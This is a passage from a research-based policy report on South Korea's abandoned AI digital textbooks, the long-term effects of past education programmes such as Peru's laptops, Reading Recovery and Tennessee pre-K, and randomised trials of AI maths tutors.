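Stopping also saved money. Subscriptions were forecast to cost 336 billion won in 2025, rising to 1.07 trillion in 2028, and regional education offices were to pay for them from their general grants. The auditors criticised the ministry for announcing this to the regions without consulting them first. The forecasts for 2026 to 2028 total about 2.5 trillion won, well over what the state had spent on preparation. The saving is very uncertain, however, because the parliament's research service had estimated total fees for 2025 to 2028 at anywhere from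 1.93 to 6.62 trillion won. Still, if the ministry had considered only the 1.41 trillion won already spent, it might have carried on and spent far more on books that most pupils never opened.

The publishers bore much of the rest. Chunjae Textbook began a restructuring in March 2026 that could eliminate hundreds of jobs, and Woongjin Thinkbig left the business. Park Jong-jin reports in *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접* (2026) that the publisher Visang Education spent 37.3% less on research in the first three quarters of 2026 than a year earlier, and i-Scream Media spent 66% less. Sales and profits rose at both companies, so they seem to have become less willing to invest in new products rather than simply short of cash. That would make it harder to find suppliers for a second attempt at AI in Korean schools.

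More than ten publishers filed a damages suit for 200 billion won (about $129 million) on 23 June 2026, and Chunjae Education was preparing its own. Hong writes that the plaintiffs had at first agreed to keep the case quiet because they still sell to the ministry and to schools. The publishers argue that they invested in good faith, relying on government policy, and lost their money when the policy changed. A contract can limit such claims in advance, but here the publishers had built the product on a promise of compulsory use and were to recover their investment later through subscriptions.

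The publishers' earlier suits have so far failed on procedural grounds, so no judge has yet decided whether the state treated them unfairly. On 23 July 2026, the Seoul Administrative Court dismissed Chunjae Textbook and YBM's challenge to the ministry's switch to school choice, and the publishers said they were considering an appeal (Edaily, *'AIDT' 선택 도입 취소소송 1심 각하…발행사들 "항소 검토"*, 2026). On 14 August, the same court dismissed Chunjae's suit over the ministry's notice on subscription fees (Park Min-kyung, *법원, 천재교과서 'AI 디지털교과서 이용료 고시' 소송 각하*, 2026). The publishers also filed a constitutional complaint in November 2025, and Hong expected no decision on it for at least two years. The damages suit appears to be still pending.

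### Haste or politics

Auditors and many teachers blame haste. Kim Cha-myung, the primary teacher who liked the books, said the programme failed "because everything was rushed" and that schools should have received the books gradually, after tests of whether they worked. Publishers blame the policy change after the impeachment and the election. Kim Jong-hee, chief digital officer of Dong-A Publishing, told Rest of World that the issue had become "overly politicised".

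A good deal of evidence supports the publishers. The ministry promised them a compulsory market. Adoption varied with regional politics, and it halved after the National Assembly changed the law. Even the audit had a political origin, since the Assembly requested it in February 2025, when the programme's opponents held a majority.

But the order of events counts against their account. The ministry dropped subjects from the 2026 plan before Yoon declared martial law, and Yoon's own minister ended compulsory use. Most important, the log-in data cover March to May 2025, before the election and the law. In the schools that had opted in, three in five pupils never opened the books, and the teachers' main complaint was about the product.

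Some of the low use was probably because teachers already knew about the vetoed bill and saw little point in learning software that might be gone by autumn. The way schools adopted the books might also explain some of it. Daegu's 98% adoption rate looks more like a regional policy than hundreds of separate decisions, and teachers there may have had little say. Neither factor explains why non-users described the books as digital copies of print.

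Haste also explains only part of the failure. The ministry gave the previous digital textbooks a four-year trial, and few pupils used them. The US maths platform that 41% of pupils never opened faced no impeachment or rushed timetable, and use has also been low in trials of Khanmigo. Pupils and teachers ignore a lot of school software, even when it is introduced carefully. A pilot might not have raised use in Korea, but one semester in the several hundred schools the ministry had already designated as digital leaders would have revealed the problem before the ministry promised publishers a national market.

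On balance, haste and a weak product explain the low use better than politics does, while politics explains why the programme ended so suddenly and why the publishers lost so much. The two are connected, because when the government changed, the programme's supporters had no trial results to use against the bill. Their best evidence was a survey by the publishers and their association. *75% of Teachers Who Used AIDT "Helpful for Classes"* (Choi Hye-rim, 2025) reported three days before the vote that more than 75% of teachers who actively used the books found them useful, while under 50% of non-users approved of them. But teachers who dislike a product stop using it, so active users will nearly always approve of it.

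### What nobody measured

Nobody measured whether the AI textbooks helped pupils learn. The auditors counted log-ins and asked teachers about use, and the publishers asked teachers for their opinions. None of them compared the test scores of pupils with and without the books.

The log-ins put a rough upper limit on the average effect. If the books raised the scores of the 8.1% of pupils who used them on more than ten days by 0.20 SD, a large effect by Kraft's standard, and did nothing for anyone else, the intent-to-treat effect across adopting schools would be about 0.016 SD, which is close to zero. But pupils can leave a good tutor unopened as easily as a bad one, so the log-ins can't show whether the software would have worked for a class that used it every week, and Korea's experience doesn't prove that AI tutors don't teach.

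Once the ministry let schools choose, about a third had the textbooks, which is roughly the split a trial would need. But schools' choices largely followed region and politics, so a comparison of Daegu with Sejong would mostly reflect other differences between the two cities. If the ministry had held a lottery among willing schools in January 2025 and given the textbooks to the schools that lost a year later, it could have had a first estimate of the effect on learning by the summer, when parliament voted.

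## How long the effects on pupils lasted

South Korea withdrew its AI textbooks after one semester, but any effects on pupils could last longer. To measure lasting effects, researchers need a fair comparison group and records that follow the same children for many years. Few school programmes have had both.

Where researchers have long-term results, those results differ a great deal. In some programmes, pupils did about as well several years later as pupils who had never taken part. In others, pupils lost ground and then made up some of it. In the worst cases, the loss lasted or even grew after the programme ended. A ministry can tolerate a programme with no lasting effect, since it has wasted only money and time. Lasting harm is much more serious because withdrawing the software would not repair it.

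### Peru's laptops after ten years

Peru's laptops had made almost no difference to test scores after 15 months. Supporters could still argue that teachers needed longer to learn how to use them, or that early practice with computers would help pupils at secondary school or university. *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) tested both ideas with ten years of records on 531 rural primary schools.

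They could do this because the education ministry had held a lottery among 956 schools, far more than the first trial used. The ministry later gave laptops to the first trial's comparison schools and put every one-teacher school into the programme. That still left 296 schools that had won laptops and 235 that had not. The 235 schools also received some laptops from 2011, and had 0.4 per pupil by 2019. But the results were the same for the earlier years, when the gap in computer access was wider.

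The schools did not get better at teaching with the laptops. Second-graders took a national test every year until 2016, and the difference between the two groups of schools stayed close to zero, with no upward trend. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2024), in *Laptops in the Long-Run*, an earlier version of the study, note that the share of all Peruvian second-graders who met the maths standard rose from 14% in 2009 to 34% in 2016. Without the comparison schools, the ministry could easily have taken rising scores as evidence that teaching with the laptops was improving.

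The researchers also followed individual pupils through later national tests and enrolment records. Going to a laptop school made no significant difference to pupils' scores or to whether they finished primary school, finished secondary school or enrolled at university. The only bad sign was that pupils in laptop schools moved up through the grades slightly more slowly. In a school of 100 pupils, roughly one more child a year didn't move up. From second grade on, Peruvian teachers hold back children who fail both Spanish and maths and then don't pass a summer catch-up course.

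The 2024 version was more negative. Its abstract reported that pupils from laptop schools were less likely to finish primary and secondary school on time, by 2.2 and 3.1 percentage points respectively. Even then, the researchers urged caution, because neither result was statistically significant once they adjusted for the number of outcomes they had checked. At the usual 5% threshold, checking 20 outcomes can be expected to produce about one false alarm. The 2025 version, in the *Journal of Public Economics*, reports no significant effect on completing either stage. In a May 2026 summary, Cueto and colleagues put the shortfall in finishing primary school on time at 2.1 points and add that the true figure could be zero. The newer version is the one to rely on. People who cite the study as showing that laptops stopped children from finishing primary school are misreading the older version too,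 because it found an effect only on when pupils finished.

Peru's laptop programme is most relevant to an AI tutor that pupils hardly use for schoolwork, as happened with most of Korea's AI textbooks. Such a tutor uses money and some lesson time, but pupils probably end up much as they would have without it. Peru is a poor guide to a tutor that a class uses every week in maths, because the laptops did not teach the curriculum.

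Cueto and colleagues also summarise two related studies, neither of which used a lottery. Peruvian schools that gained an internet connection scored 0.02 to 0.03 SD higher after one year and 0.06 to 0.11 SD higher after five, so some technology may take time to raise scores. Uruguay bought 585,000 of the same laptops as Peru, and pupils who grew up with them were no more likely to finish secondary school or go on to higher education. They seemed to choose science and technology degrees a little less often, and social sciences more often.

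### Reading Recovery's early gains

An early gain that later turns into a loss is more dangerous than no effect, because a school system would expand the programme based on its first results. This may have happened with Reading Recovery, a tutoring programme that Marie Clay developed in New Zealand in the 1970s for six- and seven-year-olds who struggle to read. A specially trained teacher works with one child for 30 minutes a day, for 12 to 20 weeks.

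In 2010 the US government awarded $45 million to expand the programme, and teachers trained with the money went on to tutor 61,992 children. In *Reading Recovery*, May, Sirinides and colleagues (2016) evaluated the expansion with a randomised trial of 6,888 first-graders in more than 1,200 schools. Within each school they paired pupils with similar scores and randomly chose which of the two would have lessons first. After the lessons, the tutored pupils scored 0.30 to 0.42 SD higher on a standard reading test. They had progressed about 31% faster than the average American first-grader. On the Observation Survey, the programme's own test, the gain was about twice as large.

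The lottery couldn't measure later effects because the comparison pupils had Reading Recovery lessons too, in the second half of the year (Sparks, 2022, *Concerns Raised Over Reading Recovery's Long-Term Effects*). So Henry May, who led the evaluation, used a regression discontinuity design, which relies on a cut-off instead of a lottery.

The cut-off came from the way schools allocated tutoring places. According to the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Education Department, teachers ranked pupils by their Observation Survey scores and gave places to the lowest scorers until none were left. If a school had eight places, for example, the eighth-lowest child might have scored 40 and the ninth-lowest 41. They read almost equally well in September, but only the first got a tutor. Researchers plot every child's later score against the September score and fit one line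 to the children below the cut-off and another to those above it. If tutoring made no difference, the two lines should meet at the cut-off. Otherwise, the gap between them at that point is the estimated effect. The estimate applies to children near the cut-off and is little guide to the effect on the very weakest readers.

The lottery had already measured the short-term effect, so it provided a good test of the cut-off method. May and Blakeney (2022), in *Replication of Short-Term Experimental Impacts of Reading Recovery's Investing in Innovation Fund*, used the cut-off to estimate first-grade gains on the Observation Survey. They found gains of 0.65 to 0.78 SD in schools that had joined under the federal grant, close to the lottery's result.

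For pupils who started in 2011–12, the estimated gain on the Observation Survey fell by more than half in roughly five months, from 0.68 SD straight after the lessons to 0.30 SD at the end of first grade. May and colleagues also looked at third-grade scores in 2016, but called the data "far too sparse" for a conclusion.

They presented a fuller answer in April 2022, about eleven years after the trial began. *Long-Term Impacts of Reading Recovery through 3rd and 4th Grade* (May, Blakeney and colleagues, 2024) draws on 9,879 third-grade and 6,345 fourth-grade scores from state reading tests. Former Reading Recovery pupils scored 0.19 to 0.43 SD below similar pupils who had not taken part, a large gap by the usual standards of education research and equal to between half a grade level and a full one.

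### Whether Reading Recovery did harm

The main weakness of the long-term study is missing data. Sparks reports that the researchers could trace fewer than a quarter of the pupils into third grade and only 15% into fourth. Losing pupils biases a result only if different kinds of pupils disappear from the two groups. For example, if the tutored children who became good readers were more likely to change schools, the programme would look worse than it was. May's team compared the pupils who went missing from each group and found no differences, but they could check only the characteristics that schools recorded. Timothy Shanahan, a reading researcher who has criticised the programme since the 1980s, wrote in *How Can Effective Teaching Do Harm?* (2026) that the analysis of missing data in the 2024 article was convincing.

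The What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that reviews education research, was stricter. In *Reading Recovery* (2023), its reviewers gave the lottery-based trial their highest rating but rejected the 2022 versions of the papers that used the cut-off. They said the study didn't qualify as a regression discontinuity design because the analysis used a different score from the one that had decided who got lessons. They also found too little evidence that the two groups had been similar at the start. Shanahan found no separate rating of the 2024 article.

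The Reading Recovery Council of North America, which supports the programme, makes similar points in *Revisiting the Recently Reported Longitudinal Study of Reading Recovery*. It stresses the missing pupils and argues that the groups were never comparable because the untutored children were better readers to begin with. The second argument partly misunderstands the method, which is designed for groups that start at different levels and adjusts for the difference. But the adjustment depends on using the right starting score, so the Clearinghouse's objection gives the council's argument some support.

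The council also points to a British study that found benefits at age 16. The Clearinghouse's figures for London pupils ten years after the programme are less clear. Former Reading Recovery pupils did 0.52 SD better in their exams than comparable pupils in schools without the programme, but only 0.03 SD better than comparable pupils in their own schools. The larger figure may simply reflect better schools. The smaller one may understate the benefit if specially trained teachers also helped their other pupils. The comparisons were also small, with 222 pupils in one and 133 in the other, so the London results can't establish whether the benefits lasted.

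The main rival explanation is that schools stopped helping too soon. The strongest evidence for it, from APM Reports' *New research shows controversial Reading Recovery program eventually had a negative impact*, is that about 40% of the tutored children got no further reading support after first grade. May thought it plausible that these children lost their gains because they didn't get help in second and third grade. But the tutored children were more likely than the comparison group to get extra help later, so a shortage of support can't easily explain why they ended up behind. Schools may have given them more help because they were already falling behind.

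Critics offer another explanation, that Reading Recovery teaches children to work out words from pictures and context, which works in first-grade books but fails in harder ones. Shanahan suggests that intensive help may undermine confidence, because a child who still struggles after 60 private lessons may conclude that trying is pointless. He thinks it more likely that the weakest readers have problems that no 20-week programme can solve, and he describes all these ideas as hunches. May would not call the programme harmful, and told K-12 Dive that he was unsure whether to blame it or the schools that failed to follow up.

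On this evidence, the early gains quite likely disappeared, and the later losses are probable but not certain. Either conclusion is bad for a programme that costs up to $10,271 per pupil, especially because its supporters had justified the price by saying that successful pupils would need no further help.

Reading Recovery is more like an AI tutor than the laptops are, because it also offers one-to-one help that adapts to the pupil. Two of the explanations for the loss apply easily to AI tutors. A pupil could learn how to get the next hint out of the software, which helps only while the software is available. And a pupil who gets constant help may never learn to cope with being stuck. But the size of the loss is a poor guide to what would happen with AI tutors, because Reading Recovery pupils are six or seven and learning to read, while England's AI tutors are for teenagers studying other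 subjects. Schools can also keep using an AI tutor for years, so they would have less reason to withdraw support abruptly, unless they cancelled the contract.

### Tennessee's pre-kindergarten

An early gain also became a loss in Tennessee's free preschool program for four-year-olds from low-income families, and there is less doubt about this result than about Reading Recovery's, where pupils were missing. The preschool program runs for at least five and a half hours a day during the school year. Vanderbilt University, whose researchers evaluated it, puts its size at more than 18,000 children and its cost at $86 million in 2018–19.

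*Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) followed 2,990 children who applied for 2009 or 2010 to 79 preschool sites with more applicants than places. A lottery offered 1,852 of them a place and put the other 1,138 on a waiting list. State records still covered 90% of the sample in sixth grade, when the children were about 12, so missing data are a much smaller problem than in the Reading Recovery study.

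At the end of the preschool year, the children who attended were ahead, especially in early literacy. By the end of kindergarten, one year later, most of the advantage had gone. In third grade, the children with an offer scored below the others, and by sixth grade the gap had grown:

| Subject | Third grade | Sixth grade |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or English | −0.06 SD (could be chance) | −0.13 SD |
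| Maths | −0.12 SD | −0.18 SD |
| Science | −0.10 SD | −0.13 SD |

These are intent-to-treat effects, and about a third of the children on the waiting list also eventually got a place in the state programme. Durkin and colleagues estimate that the effects were nearly twice as large for children who attended because of the lottery, with a loss of 0.33 SD in sixth-grade maths.

Behaviour was worse too. By the end of sixth grade, 23% of the children with an offer had at least one recorded breach of school rules, compared with 19% of the others. More of them were also receiving special education, 11.7% against 8.4%, but this isn't necessarily a sign of harm, because an extra year in school gave staff more time to notice children's difficulties.

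Nobody has found a convincing explanation. The programme was good by the usual standards, with qualified teachers on public school pay. Durkin and colleagues suggest that preschool mostly taught skills that children can master completely, such as knowing the 26 letters, and that the other children picked these up in kindergarten anyway. That would explain the fade-out but not the losses. They also wonder whether classes of 20 four-year-olds need so much adult control that the children don't learn to control themselves.

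In The Hechinger Report's *Behind the findings of the Tennessee pre-K study that found negative effects*, the preschool researcher Steven Barnett argues that it isn't logical to attribute the results to preschool without considering how it interacts with later schooling. There is some support for this, because among the 12% of children who went on to both better schools and better teachers, those who had attended preschool did better in third grade than those who hadn't. But later schooling can't explain the gap by itself, since the two groups went on to schools of similar quality.

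Some preschool benefits do last. Researchers at Georgetown University found that the universal preschool programme in Tulsa, Oklahoma, had lasting benefits, including a 12-point rise in college enrolment, according to NASBE's *Universal Pre-K in Tulsa*. Tulsa had no lottery, so part of the difference may come from the families who signed up. *How a Preschool Intervention Affected High School Outcomes* (Bierman, Heinrichs and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised study of 356 children from Head Start, the federal preschool programme. Some of their classrooms had added lessons on social and emotional skills and early literacy. In high school, pupils from those classrooms had fewer behaviour problems, by 0.27 SD, but the lessons had no direct effect on their grades or on whether they graduated on time.

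Head Start itself shows how hard it is to predict adult outcomes from test scores. In its one large randomised study, early gains in literacy and language had vanished by the end of kindergarten. But a study comparing children who attended around the 1980s with siblings who did not found benefits in adulthood. When other researchers extended that study to children who attended later, they found mostly negative effects. So Tennessee's children, now around 20, may do better or worse as adults than their sixth-grade scores suggest.

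Most of Tennessee's experience applies only weakly to AI tutors, because the children were four, they attended all day, and most of the children without a place stayed at home or with relatives. The point about skills is more relevant. An AI tutor that drills pupils on material their classmates will master a few months later would show a gain in the summer and none the following year. Durkin and colleagues cite Bailey and colleagues' advice to target skills that are important, that teaching can improve, and that children wouldn't have acquired anyway.

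### What pupils recover after losing lessons

A useless AI tutor at the least takes up lesson time, so it matters whether pupils later make up for lost lessons. Researchers have followed pupils after earthquakes, strikes and the pandemic closed their schools for long periods.

In October 2005 an earthquake in northern Pakistan killed more than 70,000 people and closed schools near the fault line for an average of about 14 weeks. The economists Tahir Andrabi, Benjamin Daniels and Jishnu Das surveyed families four years later. Adults and public buildings had largely recovered, but children near the fault line were about a year and a half of schooling behind similar children further away, a gap several times longer than the closures. The most likely reason is that teachers carried on with the normal curriculum when schools reopened, and pupils who couldn't follow fell further behind each year.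 Children whose mothers had finished primary school showed no loss, presumably because they got help at home. The earthquake also brought grief and poverty, so closed schools were probably not the only cause.

Argentina's teachers went on strike so often from the 1980s onwards that the average pupil lost 88 days of primary school. David Jaume and Alexander Willén compared people from different provinces and years of birth, who had missed different amounts of school. By their thirties, men with the average exposure to strikes earned 3.2% less than they would have without the strikes, and women 1.9% less. This is the clearest evidence that modest losses of teaching time can reduce pupils' earnings as adults.

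It also allows a rough estimate for AI tutors. If a school day lasts four hours, 88 days is about 350 hours. At 18 hours a year, an AI tutor would take up 126 hours over seven years of school, about a third as much. If pupils learned nothing from the tutor and the damage were proportional to the hours lost, men would earn about 1% less as adults, and the loss for women would be slightly smaller. Both assumptions are crude, because pupils usually learn something from practice and two 15-minute sessions a week are much less disruptive than a strike. But 1% of earnings for every pupil in a country would be much more than the licence fees.

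Pandemic school closures affected the most pupils, and recovery has been partial at best. A 2023 review by Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues, covering 42 studies in 15 countries, found an average learning loss of 0.14 SD, or about a third of a school year. The loss appeared early in the pandemic and had changed little by May 2022. In US national tests in early 2024, eighth-graders scored 8 points below the 2019 level in maths, roughly 0.2 SD, and had made no progress since 2022. Fourth-grade maths scores had regained 2 of the 5 points lost. In reading, both grades were 5 points below 2019 and still falling, though reading scores had started to decline before the pandemic.

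The recovery in fourth-grade maths scores does not show that pupils caught up, because the 2022 and 2024 tests measured different children. The fourth-graders of 2022 were in second grade when schools closed, while those of 2024 were in kindergarten and lost less. Most of the eighth-graders of 2024 had been in fourth grade in the spring of 2020, and four years later they had not caught up with the eighth-graders of 2019. A ministry that tracks average scores by grade can therefore see them recover even if the affected pupils never catch up.

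School closures are an extreme case, because pupils lost most of their teaching for weeks or months. An AI tutor would replace a small part of the teaching in one or two subjects, and teachers would still be there to notice pupils falling behind. The Pakistani result applies best to subjects such as maths, where each topic builds on the previous one and pupils who haven't learned fractions struggle with algebra.

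### What one year of results would have shown

In seven of these cases, researchers measured pupils both early and several years later. The table also includes Pakistan and Argentina, which have no comparable early results.

| Case | Early result | Later result | Lasting effect on pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops, Peru | No effect on scores after 15 months | No effect on scores or completion over ten years; slightly slower grade progression | No lasting trace, or a very small loss |
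| School internet, Peru | Gain of 0.02–0.03 SD after one year | Gain of 0.06–0.11 SD after five | Growing gain |
| Reading Recovery, US | Gain of 0.30–0.42 SD after the lessons | Loss of 0.19–0.43 SD in third and fourth grade | Lasting loss, disputed |
| Preschool, Tennessee | Clear gain after one year | Loss of 0.13–0.18 SD in sixth grade | Growing loss |
| Head Start, US | Gain in literacy and language | Gone by the end of kindergarten | No lasting trace in test scores |
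| Preschool, Tulsa | Clear gain | Higher college enrolment | Lasting gain |
| Pandemic closures | Loss of about 0.14 SD | US maths scores still below 2019 in 2024 | Partial recovery at best |
| Earthquake, Pakistan | Not measured | About 1.5 years behind after four years | Probably a growing loss |
| Strikes, Argentina | Not measured | Earnings 2–3% lower in adulthood | Lasting loss |

The early result pointed in the right direction in four of the seven cases: Peru's laptops, Peru's school internet, Tulsa and the pandemic. In the other three, early gains later disappeared or became losses, so only two of the five early gains lasted. The pandemic was the only case with an early loss, and that loss did not later become a gain.

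Seven cases are too few for a reliable rate. The sample is also biased, because researchers tend to follow up programmes whose first results were good, and programmes with poor results, such as Korea's AI textbooks, usually end before anyone can learn whether those results would have improved.

In both cases where a gain became a loss, most of the gain had gone within a year of the last lesson. Reading Recovery's had more than halved by the summer, and Tennessee's had mostly gone by the end of kindergarten. The losses took longer to appear, but a school system that tested pupils again a few months after the programme ended would have known that the first result would not last. For an AI tutor, that means testing pupils again after they have stopped using it.

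## What trials of AI tutors have found

The results of AI tutor trials range from modest gains to clear harm, and much seems to depend on whether pupils use the tutor to think through a problem or to get the answer. Most trials have lasted a few weeks, and the longest one in schools lasted two years. No researchers have followed pupils for years after they used an AI tutor, as some did with Peru's laptops and Reading Recovery.

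### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low ran the two-year trial in Hamilton County, Tennessee, from 2024 to 2026. They randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each of 18 middle schools. Struggling pupils in those grades used Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their remedial maths sessions. The other grades continued their usual sessions, with small-group teaching, worksheets and, in 14 of the schools, practice software without a conversational AI. The lottery assigned 28 grades to Khanmigo and 25 to the usual sessions.

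In the first year, pupils in the Khanmigo grades gained 0.02 SD more in maths than the comparison pupils, a difference close to zero. In the second year they gained 0.084 SD more. The estimate for both years combined is 0.062 SD per school year. These are intent-to-treat effects, so they include pupils who had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions and no longer used the programme. For pupils who took part throughout the second year, the estimated gain was 0.14 SD.

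The 95% range for the combined estimate is about −0.01 to 0.13 SD, so the true gain could be anywhere from zero to more than that of the median education trial. The difference between the two years could be chance, but practice time could also explain it. Pupils practised for an average of 10.8 hours in the second year and 5.7 in the first.

If 0.062 SD is right, a package costing $15 per pupil raised scores by more than a third as much as human tutoring does in programmes for 1,000 pupils or more. That is a strong argument for buying the package, but it does little to support AI tutors, because pupils seem to have gained about as much as they would have from Khan Academy's exercises alone. Each hour of practice raised scores by about 0.007 SD. An earlier study of the same platform without Khanmigo, using the same test, found 0.005 SD per hour on average and 0.009 SD in the classrooms that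 used the time best. Within the Tennessee trial, pupils who mastered more skills gained more, while extra chats with Khanmigo made no difference once the researchers accounted for mastered skills. The trial did not randomly assign how much pupils chatted, so this is only supporting evidence.

Pupils also used Khanmigo very little. The researchers matched the messages of 563 pupils to their exercise records in the second year. Of these pupils, 96% had tried Khanmigo, but the median pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, which is when a tutor should be most useful. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Another 39% were short answers to Khanmigo's own questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, and the rest were replies such as "idk" or requests for jokes and essays. The short answers may partly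 reflect the design, because a tutor that keeps asking questions will get many of them.

Khan Academy's leaders have acknowledged that Khanmigo was "a non-event" for most pupils. In January 2026 the company made the chat window open automatically, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote. A larger redesign, in which Khanmigo starts conversations during practice, reached schools only after the trial ended.

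The researchers conclude that the main obstacle is getting pupils to engage. This is plausible, but more use may not be enough to raise achievement. In a trial of a literacy platform in US elementary schools, encouragement from human tutors increased pupils' use of the software but did not raise their achievement.

### The same exercises with and without a tutor

The Tennessee trial compared a whole package with ordinary remedial teaching, so it couldn't isolate the AI tutor's effect. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) isolated it in a short experiment in the same district, reported in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*. More than 6,000 pupils practised maths on a platform called NUMI. Separate lotteries decided which pupils also had an AI tutor and which had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

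Pupils with the AI tutor worked more slowly and tried fewer questions, but got more of them right. A week later they did no better overall, according to a November 2026 evidence review for Stanford University by Walker, Fesler and colleagues. The tutor helped only pupils who also had the three-in-a-row rule, and only on material close to what they had practised. As the US think tank FutureEd points out, the session lasted just 50 minutes, so the experiment is little evidence of what months of use would do.

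*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung et al., 2026) reports a five-month trial in Taiwan with 770 high school pupils who were learning to program. Every pupil had the same AI tutor, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. For some, software chose the next exercise based on how they were working, including how they behaved in conversations with the tutor. The others did the exercises in a fixed order from easy to hard. The pupils whose exercises were chosen by the software scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam without AI, and the gain was larger for beginners and for pupils at less selective schools.

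That is one of the better results from a school trial, but it measures the benefit of choosing exercises well, which computer-assisted learning has long tried to do. Because both groups had the AI tutor, the trial doesn't show whether pupils would have learned less without it. Conversations with the tutor may still help indirectly, by giving the software more information about what a pupil finds hard.

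### Gemini lessons in Sierra Leone

*Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026) reports one of the largest gains in a school trial. The randomised trial, in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone, tested Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that asks questions and gives hints instead of simply answering. Google co-wrote the report on its own product through its LearnLM team, which works on adapting the company's AI models for teaching. Fab AI, an education technology organisation, led the evaluation.

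A lottery within each school and grade chose half of the 48 maths classes to use Guided Learning in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Pupils worked in pairs on one device, one typing and the other taking notes, and swapped roles each lesson. Teachers set the goals, wrote the opening prompts and led a class discussion afterwards. Unlike in Tennessee, pupils therefore didn't have to decide whether to ask for help. Classes used Gemini for about 15 hours on average, and 69% of pupils reached the planned 12 hours.

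Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 SD higher in maths than those in the other classes. The 95% range runs from 0.027 to 0.488 SD, so the true gain could be anywhere from negligible to very large. An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing who had used Gemini, and the researchers had registered their plan in advance. These are good safeguards against bias when a developer tests its own product.

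*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Google DeepMind's announcement (Ghahramani, 2026), gives the number of pupils as 1,763. That figure includes everyone who took at least one of the two tests. The main estimate uses the 1,423 who took both.

Pupils who were already good at maths benefited most. The researchers estimate that a pupil who started 1 SD above average gained about 0.45 SD, and one who started 1 SD below gained about 0.06 SD. *Teaching with Gemini* describes this as a common pattern in educational technology and says the company wants to reverse it. A school system that buys an AI tutor to narrow gaps should take this pattern seriously, although the Taiwanese results point the other way and the Tennessee trial found no clear difference between stronger and weaker pupils.

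An appendix shows that results also differed by grade, with a gain of about 0.35 SD in grade 8 and a loss of 0.08 SD in grade 7. Only 16 of the 48 classes were in grade 7, so their result may not be reliable. But grade 7 pupils had the same kind of lessons with the same software, and nobody has explained why they didn't gain.

Each school also had a field monitor throughout the trial, who charged the tablets, dealt with faults and logged cancelled lessons. A national programme would struggle to provide one for every school. But teachers received only five to six hours of training and no coaching afterwards, a level of support that a ministry could probably provide.

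The gain per hour was about twice as large as in Tennessee. Structured lessons may be one reason. Another may be that the tutor was compared with weaker teaching, because qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone. Oreopoulos and Low also cite a trial in 11 schools in Ghana, where two sessions a week with Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp, raised growth in scores by about 0.36 SD. Mindspark's large gains in India fit the pattern of larger gains where trained teachers are scarce. Countries with few trained teachers therefore have a better case than Tennessee does for deploying AI tutors quickly, provided that the weakest pupils gain too.

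### When the chatbot gives the answer

The clearest evidence of harm comes from Turkey, where Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,000 high school pupils to three groups for four 90-minute maths practice sessions over a semester. One group used an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Another used a version that drew on teachers' guidance and gave hints without revealing answers. The comparison group had no AI.

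Pupils with unrestricted access did much better on the practice problems, but on a later exam without AI they scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had access. Bailey (2026), in *AI works in education when it makes learning harder, not easier*, says the likely reason is that they asked for answers and copied them. The version with hints largely removed the harm, leaving pupils about where they would have been without AI. The trial therefore supports restricting what a tutor will do, but it doesn't show that a restricted tutor teaches more than ordinary practice.

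Later studies complicate the rule that a tutor should withhold answers. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment with 199 US college students in which those who immediately received the correct answer and an explanation learned more than those who first had to work through hints. College students who choose to join a study may read an explanation that a bored 14-year-old would skip. Still, a ministry shouldn't assume that a tutor is safe just because it refuses to give answers.

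In a trial with 344 English pupils aged 14 and 15, close to the ages that England's programme will serve, pupils who took notes on two history-style reading passages understood and remembered more than pupils who only used a chatbot. Yet the pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it helped more. Pupil satisfaction surveys are therefore poor evidence that a tutor works.

Pupils would still use chatbots if schools kept AI tutors out. In a National Literacy Trust survey, two-thirds of 13- to 18-year-olds said they used AI to support their literacy and learning, according to *EEF launches three landmark studies*, from the Education Endowment Foundation, England's main education research body. Walker and colleagues also report a study of 3.2 million answers on ALEKS, a maths practice platform used in the US from fifth grade to college. After ChatGPT appeared, older students spent less time on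 problems that were easy to paste into a chatbot. In supervised tests, their odds of answering such problems correctly fell by about 25% relative to problems that were hard to paste. If this happens without any school policy, a restricted tutor could help simply by replacing worse habits. No trial has tested whether pupils who have a school tutor use other chatbots less.

### Human tutors who check every message

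*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a smaller, much more closely supervised trial that Google's LearnLM team ran that year with Eedi, a UK maths platform. The trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools over seven weeks. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform gave either a written hint or a text chat with a tutor. A human tutor wrote the messages in some chats. In others, LearnLM drafted them, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each one before the pupil saw it.

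The tutors sent 74% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. They found five factual errors and nothing harmful. They most often edited drafts to fix the pacing, because LearnLM kept asking questions after pupils had understood or lost patience.

Pupils who had chatted with the supervised AI answered the first question of the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for pupils helped by a human tutor alone and 56.2% for those who got a written hint. The 5.5-point difference between supervised AI and human tutors could easily be chance, since its uncertainty range is −1.4 to +12.4 points. A single multiple-choice question is also a narrow measure of learning. The comparison with written hints provides stronger evidence, and it suggests that conversation can help when it happens.

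The same software might not work alone. A person still read every message, which costs money, and the platform presented the tutor as human. Pupils may try harder for a person than for a program. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, the study behind the Tes report of 1 December 2026, found that AI maths teaching was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition.

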